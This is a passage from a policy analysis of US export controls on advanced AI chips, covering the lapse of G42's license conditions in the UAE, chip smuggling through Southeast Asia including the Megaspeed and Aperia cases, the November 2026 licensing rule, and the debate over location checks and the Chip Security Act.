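On diversion, BIS cites the UAE's own export control system and the American export control officer stationed there. Both matter because the officer can visit a data center and the local authorities can stop a shipment. But BIS offered no evidence of how G42 had performed under its license, which would have been the best argument for no longer requiring one. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), from Reuters, reports that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the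 multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of goods to control. The quality of the UAE's national system is therefore more important than it is for most other A:5 countries.

BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year across all kinds of goods and save $950 in paperwork. By eliminating those applications, BIS also gave up the chance to set license terms for those exports.

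### The case that the conditions lapsed

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments, and that the limits on Chinese remote access have also lapsed.

This fits section 750.7(i) of BIS's regulations, which ends a license condition once the goods no longer need a license. G42's chips stopped needing one on July 10, so the conditions seem to have ended even for chips it already had. If G42's approval expires in April 2027, new chips will need a license again, but section 750.7(i) does not provide for reviving the conditions on the old ones.

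Just Security overstates G42's access by calling it "near-unfettered". G42 still needs a license to send a chip to China or sell one to an unlisted Emirati company. BIS also warned that being on the list does not override the controls on dangerous users and uses in part 744 of its regulations. But the critics were right about the safeguard that mattered most for a cloud provider, because in July part 744 had no general limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

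Core42 defends the change in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) and disputes some of the commentary on it. G42 and Core42 have reasons to keep up their standards. They have already paid for their compliance systems, G42's contract with Microsoft still binds it, and BIS may have to decide in a few months whether to renew their approval. But BIS can no longer enforce the standards that only G42's license required.

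### The business ties

Critics also object to who benefits. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The token's issuer, World Liberty Financial, was founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. According to Just Security, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty before the November 2025 chip approvals. The adviser, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, also controls G42.

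Senator Warren called the July rule "corrupt" and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. She said the president had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake. CNBC notes that nothing in the rule shows these dealings influenced the decision, and the order of events doesn't prove it either. The alliance against Iran could explain the rule by itself.

The suspicion is hard to settle because the license terms are secret. If BIS had published what it required of G42 and whether G42 complied, outsiders could judge whether the company had earned its new status.

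### What the November 2026 rule restored

The new limit on remote access, section 744.24, is in part 744, so it applies to G42 despite G42's place on the list. Since November 19, 2026, G42 has needed a license for large rentals to Chinese companies, though existing rentals can continue without one until February 17, 2027. No such limit applied during the 132 days between the two rules, but there is no public evidence that G42 took on large Chinese customers in that time.

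Suppose G42 has 10,000 B200s in Abu Dhabi. The current rules would treat its options as follows:

| What G42 does | Does it need a license? |
|---|---|
| Moves 2,000 chips to another of its own data centers in the UAE | No |
| Sells 2,000 chips to an unlisted Emirati company | Yes |
| Ships any of the chips to Shenzhen | Yes |
| Rents 2,000 chips to a Shanghai company to train a language model | Yes, since November 19 |
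| Rents 200 chips to the same company, with no other Chinese customers | Usually not |
| Rents 2,000 chips to a Shanghai video app for its recommendations | No |

The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 1% of the computing power that BIS approved for G42 in 2025. G42's main business with Chinese companies would therefore have to stay small or go through BIS, which is an improvement on the situation in July.

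The rule does not bring back the other conditions. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists no cybersecurity standards, guards or regular inventories for the UAE. G42 could lose track of 500 chips without having to report it. Section 744.24 also does nothing to prevent the theft of model weights from G42's servers.

In one way, the new control is stronger than the terms that lapsed. It applies to every country, regardless of its group, so BIS cannot remove it by accident when it moves an ally to a more favorable group. The text is also public, so companies and members of Congress can see exactly what it requires.

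Nvidia's plan to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence may bring back some location reporting. Core42 rents out AI chips, so Nvidia might count it as a neocloud. Core42 would then have to give the data to Nvidia, and BIS would get it only by asking.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia stayed in its old country group, so Humain still needs licenses and its 2025 conditions still apply. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that Humain would add 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. At the 2025 ratio of 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, 84 megawatts could power about 29,000 chips, or fewer if they are newer models that use more power.

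The expansion probably needs a license even though the customer is American. The November 2026 rule's exclusion for US-headquartered companies covers only the five countries that the rule added, and Saudi Arabia isn't one of them. BIS can therefore set terms for the whole expansion, such as daily location checks, which Nvidia's software did not offer when BIS wrote the first Humain license. BIS has no similar opportunity with G42 until G42's approval comes up for renewal.

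The Humain and G42 deals differ in what BIS can do if something looks wrong. If Humain's reports stopped, BIS could suspend its license over the missing reports alone. This does not show that chips are safer in Riyadh than in Abu Dhabi. BIS has kept Humain's terms and record as secret as G42's, and the two companies may pose different risks.

The difference may not last. Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other partners. If BIS copied the rule for Saudi Arabia and listed Humain, Humain's conditions would end when the new rule took effect, even if no one had decided they were no longer needed.

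### Terms that outlast the license

G42's license conditions lasted for only a small part of the chips' useful life before BIS ended them in a decision meant mainly to reward an ally. Any condition that exists only in a license can end this way, because governments drop license requirements for reasons unrelated to how well a buyer has behaved.

BIS could have given the UAE the same diplomatic reward and kept the safeguards by writing them into Supplement No. 8. A listed company would get chips without waiting for a license as long as it filed an inventory twice a year, admitted inspectors and ran location checks. BIS will have another chance to do this when its approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. It could renew the approval on published terms that cover every controlled chip the companies hold, including those that arrived under the 2025 license. Being classed as American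 should not exempt the companies from these terms, because it does not make their server rooms more secure.

A later rule could still delete these terms, although BIS would have to do so openly. The Chip Security Act would be harder to undo, but it covers the location of chips, not customers or cybersecurity. For the next Saudi shipments, BIS could also require each exporter to write the main duties into its sales contract for the life of the chips. Humain would then still owe the seller its inventory reports if Saudi Arabia moved to A:5, though BIS would have to rely on the seller to enforce that duty.

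## Diversion through Southeast Asia and the 2026 license requirement

BIS could set conditions on chip exports to the Gulf because they required licenses, but exports to Southeast Asia's main data center markets usually didn't. Until November 19, 2026, a company in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia could generally buy any number of H100s without a license, unless it or its parent was headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A smuggler could therefore avoid license review by ordering through a local company that looked legitimate.

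### How the chips get to China

Feldgoise told Tavenner that each sale between the chip designer and the final user creates an opportunity for smuggling, and that US police have trouble intervening because factories abroad make the chips.

Grunewald described the usual method to Transformer. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone asks questions, the shell company has disappeared. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

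The buyer also has to mislead the supplier about who will use the servers. It can name itself as the end user and produce a lease for a data center that it never intends to fill. If inspectors announce a visit, it needs something to show them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment.

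Restricted chips are also diverted through routes outside Southeast Asia. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted chips using Chinese government records, trade data and company records, and found that Chinese universities had acquired some of them.

### The Aperia case

Singapore's prosecution of the Aperia Group shows the method. Prosecutors accuse three Aperia executives of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

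Police allege that two other Singapore firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be 7,336 chips. Early investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone on to Malaysia. Where they went after that is less clear, and the charges do not depend on it.

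An anonymous tip started the investigation. The executives had allegedly falsified the suppliers' paperwork, so none of it would have revealed the resale.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Much of the recent political pressure comes from a larger and less settled case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of serving Chinese customers. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, quotes press reporting that Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

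Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no chips, according to an unnamed Indonesian official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The subsidiary is not on the tenant list at its registered address, a Jakarta building where it works out of another company's office.

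The same official said that most of the hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. This is one anonymous account, and private jets could account for little of the gap unless the smugglers took the servers apart, because complete servers holding 50,000 chips would weigh around 800 tons and take hundreds of flights. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. It has also announced an inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

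### How many chips reach China

CSET cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET doesn't name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate and two others, with 90% ranges in parentheses. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
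|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips, 2024** | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| **Chips, 2025** | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| **Chips, both years** | None | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| **H100 equivalents, both years** | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

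Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. The first method starts with the roughly 157,000 chips that smugglers diverted, according to indictments and news reports. Epoch AI lowers that count to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all diversion. The result depends most on that fraction, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

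The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024. CNAS had earlier found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

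The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. Two disputed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for more than four-fifths of the chips on the list of alleged diversions. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse in Johor, Epoch AI's first estimate would fall considerably.

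Customs data provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Aperia, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 128,000 chips. Some of the gap may be legitimate trade, because customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made. A server built in Penang and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong.

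This evidence does not support a precise number, but it seems very likely that roughly 100,000 chips or more were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate would equal about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. Singapore had already charged three men in the Aperia investigation. Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed later weakened his claim, although missing chips aren't necessarily in China. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid a scandal over his ties to Megaspeed's former managing director. At a hearing on December 3, senators pressed him on how many chips smugglers had diverted. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) examines the questions still open after the hearing.

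### The requirement for five countries

BIS released its new rule within days of Huang's resignation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as rushing to impose the restrictions.

The rule requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. A company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a license to sell its used H100s to another company in the city. BIS's summary gives no minimum quantity and excludes only buyers with US headquarters or a US parent. The secretary of commerce can add other countries, and will probably need to if smugglers move their business to, say, the Philippines.

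The rule also affects local chip designers. If a Singapore company uses a foreign factory to make an advanced chip, BIS may presume that the chip is a controlled data center chip. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the five countries' risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since a higher-than-normal risk might be manageable with conditions. Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence. The cases above make it easy to see why BIS chose Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but Brazil is harder to explain because no obviously Brazilian company appears among Epoch AI's cases.

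BIS promises case-by-case review of large rentals to Chinese companies, but its summary gives no review standard for ordinary sales to the five countries. It seems to have added the five to the older license requirement for D:1 and D:4 countries. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed approval for most countries in those groups. If that policy applies, a well-documented buyer in Bangkok should usually get its chips after some delay, though it may not if BIS treats the risk of diversion as unacceptable in practice.

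The summary also offers no exemption or faster review for chips with location checks. A buyer can volunteer them in an application, and BIS can make them a condition of approval, but nothing published indicates that they will help. BIS may already plan to prohibit Chinese customers from using the chips remotely as a condition of the licenses. The Wall Street Journal reported this shortly before the rule came out, according to Soeriaatmadja. The prohibition would be stricter than the worldwide control on rentals, which has a threshold.

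### What the importing countries did

Malaysia had acted first, in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act for anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country. This gave Malaysian customs legal grounds to stop a shipment even when no Malaysian law banned the sale.

A permit rule works best on companies that apply for permits. A smuggler can declare the servers as ordinary computers, so customs officers have to detect the false declaration. They also need to know which chips entered the country to tell which have left, and Malaysia's request in December 2026 for the names of its own importers suggests that they often didn't. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that in November the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had reexported the chips in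 question.

Singapore has relied on prosecution. By mid-November 2026, it had charged five people and six companies in the Aperia investigation. Police had also frozen about S$1 million in bank funds and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. The charges include fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering. These are all crimes under Singapore law, so prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to a supplier but don't have to enforce US export rules.

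This is a good reason for BIS to require detailed written promises from buyers. If a buyer in Singapore signs a statement that its servers will stay at a named address and that no one else will own them, a later sale may be evidence of fraud in Singapore as well as a violation in the United States. Prosecution is slow, though. The first charges came in February 2025, and new defendants were still appearing in court 21 months later.

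Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously to the new rule. Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub, and its ministries said they were consulting companies and US authorities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the country was prepared and would look more closely at data centers because it did not want to become a transshipment hub. Ang quotes no government that refused to cooperate.

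### Large purchases in Asia

The requirement will matter most for purchases as large as the one planned for Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. Firmus, an Australian AI company, and DayOne, a Singapore-based data center operator, plan a 360-megawatt campus there with up to 170,000 Nvidia chips, nearly five times the number BIS approved for G42 in November 2025. Deliveries are due to start in 2027.

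Neither company is American, so the chips will apparently need licenses. Exporters will also have to check DayOne's ownership, because it began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data center company. No license terms are public. Soeriaatmadja reports that a much smaller project, run by the Indonesian joint venture Raia Grid, was due to start assembling 140 to 150 Nvidia chips in West Java in December 2026. Any of those chips still outside Indonesia when the rule took effect would seem to need a license too, unless they were already in transit and qualified for a 30-day grace period.

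Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, by contrast, predate the rule. At the time, BIS had no general license requirement for these destinations, so it had no routine opportunity to ask for an inventory, a first location check or advance consent to inspections.

Outside the five countries, the largest announced Asian purchase is South Korea's. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. South Korea is in Country Group A:5, so those chips generally don't need a license, and Nvidia announced no location or reporting requirements with the deal.

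### Whether location checks could have replaced the requirement

BIS says it chose the five countries because of diversion, and it controls remote access separately in every country. A signed reply showing that a chip is still in Malaysia directly addresses the concern about diversion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks could also help BIS write more targeted rules.

The checks would probably have exposed the gap at Megaspeed earlier. Epoch AI assumes about 80% of its missing chips were B200s, a generation for which Nvidia's software now provides signed attestation. With a deadline for each chip's first reply, BIS would have had grounds to ask about the Indonesian racks within a couple of months of delivery. Aperia's servers are a harder case because, although the prototype showed that an H100 can sign a reply to a landmark, Nvidia didn't announce its location software until December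 2025, after the alleged sales.

But BIS would have needed a legal basis to demand the checks. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require them through export licenses, but BIS would still have had to introduce a license requirement for Malaysia. It could have made that requirement less burdensome by adding a license exception for buyers whose chips kept responding to a landmark server.

Such an exception would suit some buyers much better than others. A location check detects diversion only after it has happened, and a shell company that plans to place one large order and then close has no future deliveries to lose. BIS needs to review that company's order before it ships. Firmus, however, expects deliveries over a long period and would risk losing most of them if the first few thousand chips stopped responding to location checks.

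BIS could therefore keep requiring licenses for first orders from new companies and exempt later orders from operators whose earlier chips had all responded to location checks for, say, six months. If it had required location checks a year or two sooner, it might have been able to start with that rule instead of requiring licenses for almost every non-American buyer in five countries. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so Firmus could still propose such an exemption before the first chips ship to Batam.

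## Why chipmakers resist and what they have offered

Nvidia announced software that could estimate a chip's location almost a year before BIS imposed the new license requirement, but made it optional for customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, argued against making such checks compulsory. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has mostly left the public argument to the association and Nvidia.

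In July 2025, the association, the technology lobby TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. According to Transformer, they asked the committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to have experts review feasibility and standards before Congress passed a law. They also warned that the bill might cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling.

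### Whether the checks would work

By March 2026 the association was calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" is hard to defend, because Nvidia had announced its location software three months earlier and the committee's version of the bill also accepted on-site audits, which need no new technology.

Nvidia's representatives seem to have disagreed with the association. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes a November MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

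This account comes from one side's memory of a private conversation. Foster wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. But the account is consistent with the product Nvidia had already announced, so Foster is probably right that Nvidia can build a location check.

"Untested" was a fairer description, because Nvidia designed its software for customers who want to monitor their own chips, and nobody has published a test in which a data center's owner tries hard to fool it. The association also represents many companies, and a check that is easy for Nvidia could be hard for a smaller chipmaker whose products have no signing key. Both points are reasons to test the checks and phase them in, but not to wait for a full review before passing any law, since the Act already gives Commerce a year to write the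 rules and requires it to ask for public comment.

### Cost and delay

The original bill required the mechanisms within 180 days. Transformer reports that critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The objection would be a good one if the bill required new hardware, but the H100 prototype needed only software. Congress has since extended the deadline to a year and accepted audits, which addresses most of the complaint.

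The checks themselves are cheap. The highest published estimate for running the landmarks is $12.50 per chip a year, if a million chips share the cost. A chip that rents for $2.50 an hour earns $60 a day, so getting chips one day sooner could pay for almost five years of checks. A month's delay in licensing would cost the buyer about $1,800 per chip in lost rental income.

However, neither BIS nor the Act guarantees such a bargain, so chipmakers would have to pay for the checks without knowing whether they would gain any sales. The industry would have a better case if, instead of opposing the checks, it asked for a deadline on license decisions in exchange.

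### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to sell it there anyway. In mid-July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and it prepared to resume sales.

On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either feature.

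Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a longer statement, published in English and Chinese, that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware and shouldn't have them. Transformer explains that Nvidia sees fears about backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because both make foreign customers trust its products less and could reduce its market share.

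The summons shows that this fear is reasonable. The Chip Security Act had given Beijing grounds to question an American product while it was still only a bill. Some buyers will not care about the technical difference between a chip that reports its location and one that a foreign government can switch off.

China's reaction to the H20 is weaker evidence about buyers elsewhere. China was promoting its own chips and had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Its regulator also questioned the H20 even though the chip had no location check, so leaving the feature out did not protect Nvidia. Location checks are mainly for chips in places like Malaysia and the Gulf. In the Gulf, G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting requirements to get Nvidia's products.

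Nvidia also has less business to protect in China than it used to. According to Faisal, the company has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter.

### New openings for attackers

Reber also argued that a built-in control is a permanent weakness, because attackers will eventually find it. He cited the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held the keys needed to listen in. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the government later abandoned the project.

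The comparison works well for a remote off-switch, since someone could steal the key that controls it, but badly for a delay check, in which the chip only signs a random number. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify distances but could not read a customer's data or stop a chip. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a chip can confirm its location without sending any of its user's data.

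A location system still adds some risk. Flaws in the monitoring software could expose the valuable servers it runs on. A hostile government could also use a central registry of chips, owners and locations to choose targets, as the attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf suggest. Large data centers are hard to hide, but the registry would show whose chips were inside. BIS could reduce this risk by collecting the full records only for audits and failed checks.

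Foster's next bill may revive the security objection in a stronger form. Newsroom America reports that he plans to propose operating licenses for advanced chips in 2027, which would require a check before a chip can connect. A failure in that system could stop honest customers' work, which a failed location check would not do.

### "No evidence" of diversion

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that there was any evidence of diversion, implying that expensive safeguards were unnecessary. The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to ASF and GeoComply, who cite the report, smugglers had installed the chips in data centers abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, and then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. In December 2025, Nvidia said it pursued every tip but called such smuggling "farfetched".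 Three months later, prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged that smugglers had staged thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

Huang has since dropped the general denial. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. But in remarks he prepared for House members that week, he said Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026)).

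Smuggled chips may be a small share of Nvidia's sales but a large share of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled, which would be worth about $12 billion at $25,000 each. That is 3% to 4% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the two fiscal years closest to 2024 and 2025. By the same estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power.

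### Who pays and who gains

The companies that could add location checks most easily have little to gain from them under the present rules.

| | What it pays or risks | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker** | Software, landmarks and investigations; sales that would have gone to smugglers; legal trouble if it ignores a warning | Sales that BIS would otherwise refuse |
| **Honest foreign buyer** | Installation, reports and some false alarms | Faster delivery, if BIS gives credit for the checks |
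| **Reseller** | Questions about its past sales | Little |
| **BIS** | Staff to follow up warnings | Earlier leads on missing chips |
| **Geolocation company** | Very little | New customers |

A chipmaker is paid before anyone diverts its chips, so it does not lose money to diversion as a bank does to fraud. Discovering the diversion may also lose it future sales. Much of a seller's liability under export law also depends on what it knew. If 1,000 chips in Johor stop responding to Nvidia's servers, the company has to ask why before it ships the buyer any more. Without the check, it might never have had a reason to ask. This gives chipmakers a strong incentive not to look for diversion, though none has cited it as a reason for opposing the bill.

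Competition also makes chipmakers reluctant. If Nvidia alone required tracking, customers who disliked it could turn to AMD. A law covering both companies would remove that risk, although customers could still turn to Chinese suppliers. The risk of losing customers may help explain why Nvidia did not require the checks even though its representatives considered them feasible.

Buyers would gain the most from faster approvals. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell a delayed shipment to someone else, but a company like Firmus would have an empty building and interest to pay while it waited. If BIS offered faster approvals in exchange for checks, foreign data center operators could be useful allies in support of the deal.

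### The geolocation companies

Unlike the chipmakers, GeoComply supports the Chip Security Act, because a mandate could create a large new market for what it sells. In a paper with the American Security Fund, a nonprofit advocacy group, GeoComply reports that its technology is on more than 200 million devices. The two organizations expect location verification to become the main way to comply with the Act, even though the Act would also accept inspections.

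ASF and GeoComply base part of their case on financial sanctions. The Treasury Department's sanctions office recommends that online financial companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in places like Iran, and US agencies have fined financial institutions billions of dollars for serving customers in sanctioned countries. ASF and GeoComply argue that the same idea would work for chips.

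The precedent shows that regulators can expect companies to check locations without prescribing a particular technology. But a bank can refuse the next transaction when a customer logs in from Tehran, whereas a chip in Shenzhen keeps working even if its seller knows where it is. The bank's customer also has to stay connected to get service, while a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the landmark.

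GeoComply's commercial interest doesn't make its technical claims wrong, and the paper acknowledges that network delays make distances hard to measure. Nvidia gives its own software away, so GeoComply may gain less than it hopes. Its best opportunity is probably to serve as an independent checker, since BIS has good reason not to rely only on the company that sold the chips.

### The investigations of autumn 2026

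The main criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after the department's own monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department now leads the case, according to a joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

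Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia. ABC News' sources say the company is a witness, not the subject of the investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, citing Bloomberg, reports that prosecutors want information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products. Nvidia says it cooperates with all government requests for information.

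A separate controversy is whether officials protected Nvidia. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce investigators had been working on Megaspeed for months when their work suddenly stopped. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that department investigators turned to the FBI as their cases stalled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17. If the insiders are right, better location data would not have been enough, because officials also have to let investigators act on it.

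Huang resigned on November 12 after news broke of his extramarital affairs. US authorities suspect one of the women of being a Chinese spy (CNA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026)). She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, which connected the affair to the smuggling case. Nvidia had been investigating the relationship internally, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026). Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and doesn't think he gave her confidential information.

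Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 23 to reinstate Jensen Huang, a day after President Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not consider him a security risk, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its export compliance (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

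None of this proves that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, but not knowing where its chips are has become a legal and political risk for the company. On November 17, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), a repost of an NBC News report). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, organized the letter.

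### The change in Congress

The Chip Security Act had support before the scandal. A House committee had passed the bill unanimously, and by mid-July Beijing was already denouncing it and two other chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The scandal weakened the opposition. In 2025, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over buyers in China. The White House was open to safeguards, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring location verification, but it also wanted American chipmakers to keep their share of foreign markets.

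By late November 2026, such help had become politically damaging. Huang's reinstatement angered members of both parties, and lawmakers from both called for passage of the Chip Security Act (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls, possibly enough for the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Senator Kevin Cramer (R-ND) predicted that Elizabeth Warren and Republicans on the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people". Senator Cotton called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg".

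At the December 3 hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to fight his bill, and asked how the company could now claim to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Trump may also find a veto impractical. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president will have to sign almost anything attached to the defense bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over exports. Marketplace published these views shortly before Tim Scott endorsed all three bills, so the odds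 have probably improved.

### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia began tightening its terms shortly before Huang resigned. In Southeast Asia, it reportedly required cloud companies to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 17, the board created what Nvidia describes as a permanent committee to oversee export compliance. The requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence followed on November 30.

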